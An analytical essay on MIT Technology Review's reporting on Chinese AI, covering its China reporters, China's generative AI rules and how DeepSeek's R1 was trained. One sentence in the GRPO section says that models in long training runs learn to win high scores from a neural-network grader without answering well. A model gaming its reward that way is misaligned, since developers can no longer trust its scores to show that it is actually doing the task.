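# MIT Technology Review's coverage of AI in China and DeepSeek

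## The magazine, its China reporters and the China Report newsletter

MIT Technology Review is a magazine about new technologies and their effects on business and society. It belongs to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and comes out six times a year, with further articles on its website. For most of the time since 2022, it has had a reporter covering technology in China. Zeyi Yang held that job until the summer of 2024 and wrote China Report, a weekly newsletter. Caiwei Chen joined the magazine to take over the job in January 2025, about two weeks before DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1, the language model that made Chinese AI front-page news in the United States.

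### The magazine

MIT Technology Review first appeared in 1899 as The Technology Review, and MIT's alumni association published it for most of the following century. A relaunch in 1998 turned it into a commercial magazine for executives, researchers, investors and policymakers. Since 2001 the publisher has been Technology Review Inc., a nonprofit media company that MIT owns. Circulation is about 209,000, down from 315,000 in 2003, but print is now the smaller part of the business. The magazine had 72 staff and 7.3 million page views a month, according to a company profile from around 2019. It also has several international editions, including one in China.

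Despite its name, MIT Technology Review publishes journalism, not MIT research, and an article's conclusions are those of the reporter and the people interviewed. The magazine promises in its mission statement that its coverage is "independent of any influence, including our ownership by MIT", but this is weak evidence because it is the publisher's description of itself. The Boston Globe observed in 1999, soon after the relaunch, that few articles outside the alumni pages concerned events or research at MIT.

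The same statement describes the audience as people who believe technology can solve hard problems, including entrepreneurs, investors and MIT alumni. The audience probably matters more to the China coverage than the ownership does. Such readers want to know what Chinese companies are building and whether it works, so the coverage has included electric cars, chips and social media as well as AI.

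### From AI writers to China reporters

Some of the magazine's earlier coverage of Chinese AI came from staff who covered AI in general. Will Knight, a former senior editor now at WIRED, wrote about "China's AI boom", according to a short biography from Stanford HAI. Karen Hao joined in 2018, became senior AI editor and wrote The Algorithm, the magazine's weekly AI newsletter. The Wall Street Journal then hired her to cover Chinese technology and society from Hong Kong, according to Talking Biz News, a site that tracks journalists' job moves. The site later reported that she started there in May 2022 and has since left.

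Yang, by contrast, was a China specialist who also wrote about AI. *Protocol hires Yang to cover China technology* (Roush, 2021) lists a degree from Peking University, a master's in journalism and international affairs from Columbia, and a fellowship at Rest of World, a site about technology outside the West. Yang had also arranged and interpreted interviews with Wuhan residents for reporters at other publications. Protocol, a technology news site, hired him in January 2021.

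Yang moved to MIT Technology Review within the next 22 months, since Pearls and Irritations' *Zeyi Yang* (2022), a contributor's note dated 24 November 2022, describes him as a China reporter there, living in New York. MIT Technology Review's *Zeyi Yang*, a speaker biography, extends his beat to East Asia and lists semiconductors, electric vehicles, generative AI and social media.

Yang's departure is easier to date. The Hoover Institution, a Stanford University think tank that lists new articles on Chinese technology, recorded two of his in the magazine in late July 2024, one on how to use Chinese chatbots from abroad and one on why Chinese companies were betting on open-source AI. On 15 August WIRED's editorial director announced him as a senior writer covering China in a memo to staff. *Wired hires four new editorial staffers* (Roush, 2024) printed the memo in full.

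*MIT Tech Review hires Chen as a tech reporter* (Roush, 2025) announced a successor four and a half months later, on 2 January 2025, and said Chen would start the following week. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* recounts that within a week the chipmaker Nvidia had suffered the largest single-day loss in stock market history. If the post had stayed vacant for another month, the story would have gone to someone without the languages or contacts for the beat.

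Chen was new to the magazine but had written about the Chinese internet for more than five years, most recently for Rest of World, and had contributed to Chaoyang Trap, an experimental newsletter about online life in China. Talking Biz News' *Rest of World hires Chen as China reporter* adds that she was born in Xiangyang, speaks fluent Mandarin and studied in Beijing before taking a master's in oral history at Columbia. Neither her published biography nor Yang's mentions technical training like Hao's, so both presumably rely more on the people they interview to explain the engineering inside a model, including in articles about how R1 works.

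Chen's job also looks broader than Yang's was. MIT Technology Review Italia lists eleven pieces under her name between April 2025 and January 2026. About half are about China: two on DeepSeek, and others on Chinese universities' enthusiasm for AI, on Manus (an AI agent that set off a wave of imitators) and on worn-out electric car batteries. The rest include coverage of Google's Gemini 3 model and an essay on learning to love AI-generated "slop". She was still writing about China in April 2026, when the Hoover Institution listed her article on Chinese tech workers who train AI doubles of themselves.

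### How an issue of China Report worked

China Report went out on Tuesdays. While Yang was in charge of the newsletter, the magazine called it "our only nation-specific newsletter" in an entry for an Online News Association award. According to the entry, the magazine's newsletters had almost 400,000 subscribers in total at the time, but that figure doesn't show how many received China Report.

The April 2024 issue follows the newsletter's usual format. It opens with an essay by Yang on a single subject, followed by "Catch up with China", a digest of the week's China news from other outlets. "Lost in translation" then retells a story from the Chinese press in English, and a short item closes the issue.

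These parts deserve different amounts of trust. The opening essay is staff reporting, and any specialist quoted in it gives a personal view. An item in the digest is only as reliable as the outlet that published it, since Yang chose the story but did not report it. "Lost in translation" is the most distinctive part and the most vulnerable to error, because it usually rests on one Chinese article that most subscribers cannot read, so they have to trust both the original reporter and Yang's summary. Yang was better placed than most to write such summaries. NüVoices' *What the West Gets Wrong about TikTok with Zeyi Yang* (2023), the notes to a podcast episode, mentions that he also worked as a translator and fact-checker.

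It is unclear what happened to China Report after Yang left. It most likely lapsed, though the magazine may have revived it at some point. Its sign-up page, MIT Technology Review's *When tech and control collide*, was still online in June 2026 and advertised an issue every Tuesday morning, but the page could have stayed up after the newsletter ended. The bookmarking site Tefter preserves the opening lines of several of the magazine's articles from about February 2025. One on a battery fire is labelled as coming from The Spark, another of the magazine's newsletters, while one on Chinese carmakers and humanoid robots has no China Report label. This is weak evidence that China Report had stopped, since the robot story may have been an ordinary feature. Hickey (2025), in *Louise Matsakis on Made In China*, reported that August that Yang had started a new newsletter at WIRED, called Made in China,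 with Louise Matsakis. Chen's work has reached readers mainly as separate articles.

### What the method gives a reader, and where it is weak

In a Columbia Journalism Review essay, the subject of 88 Bar's *The missing context that plagues tech reporting about China*, An Xiao Mina complained that many journalists covering Chinese technology have little experience of reporting in or about China. They may not know the language or understand what the Communist Party wants from the economy and the media. She observed that technology writers will argue over the fine differences between San Francisco and Silicon Valley but have nothing to say about the Pearl River Delta, the huge urban region in southern China.

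Yang and Chen answer much of that complaint. Both can read Chinese regulations, company announcements and social media arguments in the original, so they give English readers material that would otherwise arrive late or not at all. Even specialists missed some of this material. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, a newsletter of translations about Chinese AI, told the McKinsey Global Institute that as a student at Oxford he kept finding Chinese texts that few Western analysts had digested, and ChinAI grew out of that work. ChinAI centers on translated documents, whereas China Report used Chinese sources to support a reporter's argument. This made China Report easier to read but gave readers less of the original text to check.

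The magazine also tends to quote specialists by name, so readers can look up who they are, what they have written and whether they turned out to be right. But few people follow Chinese AI closely and will also talk to an American magazine, so the same small circle supplies much of the interpretation. Three articles that quote the same analyst give the reader only one person's opinion, and if the whole circle shares a mistaken assumption, interviewing more of its members will not expose the mistake.

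Mina's point about reporting *within* China is harder to answer. Yang worked from New York, and Chen was living there when she joined Rest of World. Hao, another of the magazine's recent writers on the subject, moved to the region only after leaving for another employer. Reporters can cover a published rule or a technical paper from abroad with little difficulty, but distance makes it much harder to find out how many chips a company owns or what its engineers tried before something worked. Chinese companies often don't answer an American magazine's questions, and its reporters then have to rely on former employees, outside experts and the Chinese press. The Chinese press is censored, so a story based on its reporting can have the same omissions.

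The coverage is therefore likely to be strongest on regulation, where the main evidence is public, and weakest on the inner workings of companies such as DeepSeek.

### The technology and the rules behind the stories

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or code. A developer trains a model on a huge number of examples, adjusting billions of numbers in the model until it predicts those examples well. The model can then produce new material of the same kind on request. The American company OpenAI made the technology famous when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Chinese search company Baidu followed with a chatbot called Ernie.

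Those internal numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run on their own machines and adapt. A company that has downloaded the weights can keep using the model even if the developer raises its prices or shuts down. The magazine usually writes "open source", which is looser because a developer can release the weights but keep the training data and code private. Openness has since become the normal Chinese strategy. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) describes Chinese models as mostly open source, cheaper than American ones and about 90% as capable, though the last figure is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement.

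Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. The usual chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and a common measure is the GPU-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. A developer who runs 2,000 chips for 30 days uses 1.44 million GPU-hours. A faster chip does more work in an hour, so totals from different kinds of chip are not directly comparable. A total for one training run also doesn't include the cost of buying the chips or of earlier failed experiments.

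Since October 2022 the United States has targeted this resource by restricting the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The magazine often calls these export controls "sanctions". The reasons for them are as much strategic as commercial. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter written for Congress, argues that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor".

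The Chinese institution that appears most often in the coverage is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. It drafts and enforces most of the country's AI rules, including those for generative AI that took effect in August 2023. The CAC also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission, and controlling what people can read and say online is central to its work. It first publishes many of its rules as drafts for comment, so a reporter who reads Chinese can compare the draft with the final text, even from New York.

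## Reporting on China's rules for generative AI

China was one of the first countries to write binding rules for generative AI. The CAC published the Draft Measures on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out, and the final Interim Measures took effect on 15 August. Yang covered the rules in several issues of China Report and argued that they were more lenient toward AI companies than they looked. He was largely right, although the small maximum fine he cited as evidence in May 2023 was weaker support than he suggested.

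### Yang's reading of the Draft Measures

In the 30 May issue, *China isn’t waiting to set down rules on generative AI*, Yang (2023) described the draft as a mix of sensible limits on AI risks and China's usual forceful intervention in its tech industry. Critics of AI in the West wanted many of the same things it required. Training data should not infringe intellectual property or privacy, algorithms should not discriminate by race, age or gender, and companies should be open about where they got their data and how they hired people to label it. But Yang thought other countries would balk at requiring users to register under their real identities and generated content to reflect the "core values of socialism". Neither requirement surprised him, since China already had real-name registration on social platforms and an established censorship system.

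*Translation* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023), a full English version of the draft, supports most of this summary, but the disclosure clause is narrower than Yang's wording implied. Companies had to describe their training data and labelling rules as regulators required, but the clause did not guarantee that the public would see the descriptions.

Yang also left out the clauses that would have troubled AI companies most. Output had to be "true and accurate", and companies had to ensure the accuracy of their training data, which is hardly possible for text collected from across the internet. If a chatbot produced something forbidden, the company had three months to retrain the model to prevent a repeat. The company was also liable as the producer of everything the model generated, even when another business had built the app and only rented access to the model. A contributor to *How will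 China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a forum run by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, objected that the original developer would have to answer for its clients' decisions about app design.

Yang's most original point was that the low maximum fine was "a tacit encouragement for companies to keep working on AI". The limit was 100,000 yuan, or about $15,000, which is trivial for any company that can afford to build a large language model, though Yang conceded that repeated fines could add up. In support, he quoted Angela Huyue Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, who had written that the Chinese government advocated for, sponsored and invested in AI as well as regulating it.

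The 100,000 yuan ($15,000) fine Yang quoted is less telling when read alongside the rest of the draft. Under Article 20, that limit applied only where no existing law set a penalty. Regulators would otherwise punish violations under statutes including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. For serious violations, the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan, 500 times the figure Yang quoted, or 5% of a company's annual revenue. Article 20 also let regulators shut a service down, which would hurt a company with one successful chatbot far more than a $15,000 fine.

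### What changed in the Interim Measures

The final rules appeared on 13 July, about six weeks after Yang's issue, and took effect a month later. Yang had expected that regulators might need a few more months to finalize the draft and that the rules would take effect months after that. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, found the final rules much more supportive of the industry than they had expected. They also noted that Premier Li Qiang had given the big technology companies a public boost the day before the rules appeared.

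The final rules cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. According to The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*, they exempt research and services that an organization or industry develops for its own use. The draft had applied to "research, development, and use", which sounded much broader. But the Chinese sentence could also mean only developers and users of generative AI who offer services to the public, and the DigiChina contributor had noticed that spring that the later articles applied only to providers. The exemption may therefore have mainly clarified the draft's scope, which would still matter to a laboratory deciding whether to start an expensive project.

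The security assessment requirement also became narrower, at least on paper. The draft required an assessment before any public launch, but the final rule requires one only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", according to a Library of Congress (2023) comparison of the two versions. That phrase is vague enough to include most popular chatbots, so the change probably helped makers of specialized tools more than companies like Baidu.

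The CAC dropped the fine. Teng (2023), in an explainer for the news agency AFP, reported that warnings and suspensions had replaced it. The CAC also softened the accuracy requirement, so companies now have to take effective measures to make output more accurate but no longer have to guarantee that it is true. It kept the requirement to uphold socialist core values, and the changes eased the demands on companies without giving users any more freedom of speech.

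These changes support Yang's conclusion better than his original evidence did. Zhang reached a similar view in an opinion piece, *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand*, and suggested that Chinese AI firms might have an advantage over American and European competitors, which faced lawsuits and tougher regulation. Yang had drawn on her work in May, so her piece does not independently confirm his conclusion.

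### The draft safety standard

The Interim Measures required companies to keep their models safe but gave little detail on how regulators would check. On 11 October 2023, a standards committee known as TC260 published a draft of detailed safety requirements that might fill this gap. Yang reported on it a week later, in an article that AIPressRoom's *China's plan to judge the safety of generative AI* reprints in part. Matt Sheehan, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had alerted him to the draft and described it as "a rubric or a playbook" for complying with vague rules.

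The draft set a specific test for training data. A company takes a random sample of 4,000 pieces of data from each source and must blacklist the source if more than 5% of them (200 pieces) contain "illegal and negative information". A source with 160 bad pieces in the sample would still pass, and if the sample was representative, a source of a billion documents could contain about 40 million bad ones. The test can't keep forbidden material out of a model by itself, which is probably why the draft also specified how many keywords and sample questions to use when testing the finished product.

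*China has a new plan for judging the safety of generative AI*, Best of AI's summary of Yang's article, notes that TC260 standards such as this draft carry no penalties but often feed into later laws. Experts employed by technology companies help write the standards, and Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have been especially influential, so some of the companies that had to pass the test had helped design such tests before.

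Later events supported his decision to treat a technical draft as important news. TC260 issued a final version, and in May 2024 the authorities published a draft national standard on the same subject. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2024), from a Georgetown University research center, lists more than 30 risks named in the accompanying documentation. Some, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information, are familiar outside China. Others concern answers about Chinese politics and history, a subject that matters later for DeepSeek's models. The national standard is now final, and Bit Wise used it in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* to explain what an engineer must do to get a chatbot approved.

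### Four expectations for 2024

In January 2024, Yang made predictions for the year in an issue titled *Four things to know about China's new AI rules in 2024*. Van Rijmenam's *Navigating the AI Maze* lists its four subjects: a comprehensive AI law, a "negative list" of areas for companies to avoid, outside evaluation of models, and leniency on copyright. Nearly three years later, Yang's predictions have proved partly right.

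He was right that China would not have a comprehensive law soon. The State Council, China's cabinet, said in 2023 that it would work toward one, and a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a proposal that August, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. The national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* found no official draft. By December 2025, regulators were considering a stopgap rulebook while the full law was on hold, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service.

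On 3 November 2026 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a Chinese news report on the promise, confirmed that the country still had no national AI law. The closest equivalent is a new article in the Cybersecurity Law that commits the state to supporting AI and supervising its risks but sets no detailed duties for companies. Yang's forecast was sound but fairly safe, since Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also raised the possibility of delay a few weeks later.

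The negative list has not appeared in the form Yang described. It was part of the academy's proposal, which Webster (2023), in the same *Forum*, summarizes as requiring permits for certain AI development activities. With a single list, companies could have seen where they needed permission and, by implication, where they didn't. Without the law, they have to work this out from separate rules and standards. The closest substitute is a list of high-risk research in China's science ethics rules, which includes highly autonomous decision-making and AI that can mobilize public opinion. That list dates from 2023, so it hardly counts as fulfilling a forecast made in 2024.

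Outside evaluation of models deserves half a point. Projects on the high-risk list need a review by outside experts, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, but institutions review most other work themselves. For public chatbots, the October 2023 draft standard let providers carry out the safety assessment themselves or hire someone else, as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* shows. The CAC does its own checks before launch, but a government censor's check of political content is rather different from an independent laboratory's tests for dangerous abilities.

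The evidence on copyright favors Yang but does not settle the matter. A Beijing court had recently granted copyright in an AI-generated image, although a lawyer quoted in *What's happening in AI-related legislation across Asia*, by the intellectual property firm Rouse, cautioned that courts would decide such claims case by case. The ruling was about who owns the output, but whether companies may train models on other people's work matters more to them. Rouse found no explicit exemption for training in Chinese law, so developers could in theory face claims.

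In 2024, a group of Chinese law professors proposed a fix for this. Their draft, Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, would allow training on copyrighted material in most cases, but it has no legal force. China Daily's *China's IP strategy adapts to AI era* (2026) reported in September that the government planned to refine intellectual property rules for AI, with an emphasis on securing ownership while software is still in development. Leniency so far seems to be more the authorities' usual practice than a right companies can rely on.

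### Rules for one technology at a time

Two of the most important rules since then were not among the four. In March 2025 the CAC and three other agencies issued labelling rules, which took effect that September. Companies must add a noticeable label to AI-generated content and another to the file's metadata. On 10 April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued measures on AI companions and other services that imitate human personalities. A University of Cologne blog post calls these the world's first regulation dedicated to such services, and says Chinese regulators now treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right.

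Both began as clauses in the Draft Measures. Article 16 required labels on generated images and videos, and Article 10 required companies to prevent "excessive reliance" on generated content. Regulators later turned each clause into a separate set of rules. Yang had described a similar pattern in May 2023, quoting Sheehan, who wrote that the strength of making rules for each technology is "its precision" and the weakness is "its piecemeal nature", since regulators need new rules for every new application. Yang compared this to playing whack-a-mole and worried that it left little time for long-term strategy.

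The companion measures show the strength of writing separate rules rather than one general AI law. A general law written in 2023 would probably have had little detail on chatbots that people fall in love with. The weakness is the burden on companies. When the start-up Zhipu AI applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors about the burden of complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*. More regulations are on the way. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported in August that lawmakers were reviewing a road safety bill with a chapter on autonomous vehicles.

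Sheehan was more hopeful about where China's piecemeal approach would lead than Yang's short quotation suggests. In *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) argued that the early rules also gave officials tools and expertise. In a passage quoted in *A brief review of China's AI industry and regulations*, he described them as "laying the groundwork for a capstone AI law". So far, China has kept adding rules but has not passed such a law.

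### Zhang's regulatory cycle

*Why the Chinese government is sparing AI from harsh regulations—for now*, from April 2024, is Yang's fullest explanation of the government's leniency. It presents Zhang's account, in which Chinese regulators leave a new industry alone while it grows, then crack down hard, then ease off once the damage becomes clear. AI was still in the lenient phase.

A crackdown works largely by frightening investors. When regulators moved against the e-commerce company Alibaba in late 2020, it lost $100 billion of market value overnight, about 36 times the $2.8 billion fine that followed. Yang's original argument about the 100,000 yuan fine therefore looks even weaker, because the fine set in a regulation is a poor guide to how much Chinese regulators can hurt a company.

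The same history helps explain why they have held back on AI. The wider crackdown that began in 2020 cost technology companies more than $1 trillion in market value. In the interview *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang said the crackdown had produced few benefits, if any, and had strengthened the companies that were already dominant. A summary of Zhang's research gives other reasons for their restraint: the government is itself deeply involved in the industry, it wants to keep up with the United States despite restrictions on chips, and AI has not yet threatened social or political stability.

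Technology companies also have some influence over the rules. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* translates a report on how the largest firms responded to the rules on AI companions. According to its introduction, many China watchers misjudge whether companies there can resist the government.

Zhang's account explains the leniency of 2023 and 2024 well, but it is hard to test because the cycle it describes has no fixed length. As of December 2026, AI companies do not appear to have suffered anything like the Alibaba episode. Regulation has tightened gradually, through standards and narrow rules. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says the CAC had become cautious about new binding rules and preferred to work through TC260, though it has since issued binding rules in the companion measures. Market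 panic is also a weaker threat to start-ups without publicly traded shares, which many of China's AI developers were in 2024. Companies like Zhipu lose that protection as they go public.

Zhang (2024) warned that leniency could leave regulation lagging behind the technology and lead to "AI-induced accidents and even disasters". One obvious gap is the exemption for research and in-house use, which lets a company build a powerful model and use it internally for months without the security assessment that the Interim Measures require for a public chatbot. The ethics rules cover some of this work, but they depend heavily on institutions reviewing themselves. An accident could therefore happen before China's most detailed safety tests, which apply when a company offers a model to the public.

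## How the magazine explained DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 on 20 January and described it as "on par with OpenAI-o1", the best-known reasoning model of the time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in steps before it answers. MIT Technology Review explained the release in two articles. Chen's *How a top Chinese AI model overcame US sanctions*, published on 24 January, was mainly about the company. A week later Will Douglas Heaven, the magazine's senior editor for AI, explained the technology in *How DeepSeek ripped up the AI playbook*.

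Both articles hold up well for pieces written within eleven days of the release. But Chen repeated a misleading description of DeepSeek's chips, and Heaven understated how much R1 had learned from worked examples. A more serious omission is that Chen's January article did not mention censorship.

### Chen's account of the company

Few American readers had heard of DeepSeek, so Chen explained where it came from. Liang Wenfeng founded it in Hangzhou in July 2023 with the backing of High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had started in 2015. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a similar history and explains that it matters because High-Flyer used AI to trade, so it already had computing infrastructure and suitable engineers.

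Chen's best source was Zihan Wang, a former DeepSeek employee who had become a doctoral student at Northwestern University. Wang described plentiful computing resources and a freedom to experiment that few new graduates get. Chen took Liang's views from an interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, and quoted academics and other outside researchers on the model. DeepSeek did not reply to her request for comment, so the only inside view came from Wang, who had apparently left on good terms.

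Chen also described DeepSeek as a rare Chinese AI company with no plans to raise funds, which is no longer true. By August 2026 it was preparing for a possible stock market listing, according to sources cited in AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026). *Deepseek，慌啥子嘛* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, reported in November that the company had raised about 100 billion yuan (roughly $14 billion) from more than 30 investors, including Tencent and China Mobile. Liang kept about 75% of the shares.

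Chen attributed the claim that R1 matched o1 to DeepSeek. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), supports the claim in mathematics. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for high school students, and o1 scored 79.2%. But o1 led by 75.7% to 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek also took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports instead of running the tests itself. Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, provided better outside evidence. On the day Chen's article appeared, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the site's ranking adjusted for writing style.

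Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, told Chen that DeepSeek had aimed for accurate answers rather than detailing every logical step, which reduced computing time. This fairly describes the training rewards, which depended on the final answer and not on the individual steps. But R1 reasons at length, and DeepSeek lists "overthinking" on simple questions among the model's faults, so the comment could easily mislead readers into thinking that R1 reasons briefly.

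### How R1-Zero learned to reason

Heaven described two stages in building a language model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous amount of text. DeepSeek pretrained V3, the model R1 is built on, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Post-training then turns the pretrained model, which DeepSeek calls V3-Base, into something people can use.

Post-training usually has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Heaven's main point was that DeepSeek had replaced both with a fully automated process in which a computer scored the answers.

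That description is accurate for R1-Zero, an experimental model DeepSeek built before R1. DeepSeek gave V3-Base questions in mathematics, coding, science and logic whose answers a program could check. In mathematics, the model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For code, the program ran a set of tests. The model received a further reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to check them automatically. It also avoided using another neural network to grade answers, since models in long training runs tend to learn how to get high scores from such a grader without answering well.

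At each of 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of many answers to each problem. Heaven also identified the method's main limit, which is that a computer can mark mathematics and code but is much worse at judging an essay.

DeepSeek made a stronger claim about this experiment than the evidence supports. As training went on, R1-Zero wrote longer answers and checked its work more often, and DeepSeek attributed the extra length solely to the model's own adaptation. In one example, the model interrupts itself with "Wait, wait" and describes an "aha moment". Its use of "wait" rose sharply after step 8,000. But at step 8,200 the engineers doubled the maximum length of an answer, and DeepSeek itself says that change caused a jump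 in both accuracy and length. V3-Base's pretraining data also included a large amount of worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning probably strengthened habits that the base model already had, which is still an important result.

### What GRPO does

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the algorithm that used these rewards to update the model. Heaven wrote that other methods need a second model to predict a score, whereas GRPO "just makes an educated guess". He explained why GRPO takes less computation, but not how it works.

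A model learns little from a correct answer it would nearly always have given, so the training algorithm compares each reward with a baseline, the model's expected reward on that question. In PPO, the older standard method, a separate "value model" predicts the baseline. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained. Predicting the baseline is especially hard when the model being trained is a reasoning model, because reasoning models often contradict in the second half of an answer what they wrote in the first.

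GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and uses the average reward as the baseline. Each answer then gets an "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct answer gets a score of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong answers less likely.

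Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare results count for more. If only one of R1-Zero's 16 answers was right, its advantage was about +3.87. If 15 were right, each of them got about +0.26 and the wrong answer got about −3.87. (These figures ignore the small reward for format.) If all 16 answers earn the same reward, there is nothing to compare. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a later variant that discards any group whose answers are all right or all wrong.

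GRPO also limits how far a single step can move the model. It caps the credit for changing an answer's probability and subtracts a small penalty as the model drifts from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a great deal over the run.

The phrase "educated guess" is defensible if it means an estimate, since 16 attempts give only a rough idea of how likely the model is to succeed. But the estimate comes from real answers that a program has marked. Using this estimate also sacrifices little quality. When DeepSeek compared the methods on a small model, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, and after careful tuning it did nearly as well.

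DeepSeek had introduced GRPO before R1, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where it raised a small model's score on a standard mathematics test from 46.8% to 51.7%. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) still uses the same advantage formula.

### R1 did use supervised fine-tuning

R1-Zero was good at mathematics but unpleasant to use. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model that DeepSeek released to the public went through four stages:

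1. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of examples. R1-Zero had produced the reasoning in them, and human annotators and V3 had rewritten it in a more natural style.
2. It applied reinforcement learning with automated marking, plus a reward for sticking to one language.
3. It fine-tuned V3-Base again on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning problems, and the rest covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions.
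4. It applied reinforcement learning once more, now with rewards for being helpful and harmless as well as correct.

R1 still used supervised fine-tuning, in two rounds. Heaven mentioned a small set of human examples near the end of the process but not the 800,000 examples used in the third stage. He also wrote that DeepSeek made R1 by training R1-Zero on the small set, but DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base, and R1-Zero supplied the raw material. The process is easy to misread. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a specialist survey since updated to cover R1, describes the third stage as starting from the second-stage model, while DeepSeek's technical appendix lists V3-Base as the starting point.

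In DeepSeek's tests, the finished R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on the AIME, and the first round of fine-tuning had lowered the score to 59.0%. On AlpacaEval, where another AI model judges general helpfulness, the score rose from 24.7% for R1-Zero to 87.6% for R1. Heaven was therefore right about where the mathematical ability came from, but the rest of the process made R1 a product that millions of people would want to use.

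He was also right that DeepSeek had reduced the role of people, even in the last stage. To train the model that scored answers for helpfulness, DeepSeek used V3 to compare pairs of answers, a job companies have often given to human raters. People still rewrote and checked examples.

The 800,000 examples also raise the question of who wrote them. In January 2025, news reports said that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek denied this during peer review, according to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a Nature news story reprinted in Scientific American. The company said R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though V3-Base's training data included web pages that contained OpenAI output. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, could not completely rule out distillation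 but thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek's method probably worked without it.

The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), describes the same mixture of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Another reviewer, Subbarao Kambhampati, told Science News that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand" (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*). DeepSeek did disclose its method, but it has not published its training data, so R1 is open-weight rather than fully open source.

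### The chips and the engineering

Chen wrote, citing Wang, that DeepSeek's chips had their performance "capped at half the speed" of Nvidia's best products. The chip was the H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. "Half" is wrong for the chip as a whole, because the H800 does the arithmetic used in AI about as fast as the H100, the chip it was based on. It is roughly right for the rate at which chips in the same server exchange data, which Nvidia had reduced from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second.

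The difference affected what DeepSeek's engineers had to overcome. If the chips had calculated at half speed, the obvious remedy would have been to use twice as many. Slow links instead leave chips idle while they wait for data. Links between servers are slower still, and *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) puts DeepSeek's at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second.

V3's design made communication between chips particularly important. It is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many specialized parts that uses only a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion at a time, which saves much calculation. But the parts sit on different chips, which must constantly send each other data. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek says it hid most of the resulting delay by scheduling the work so that chips calculate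 while data is in transit, and by writing its own code to get the most out of the links. Heaven was right to emphasize engineers who could program chips at a low level.

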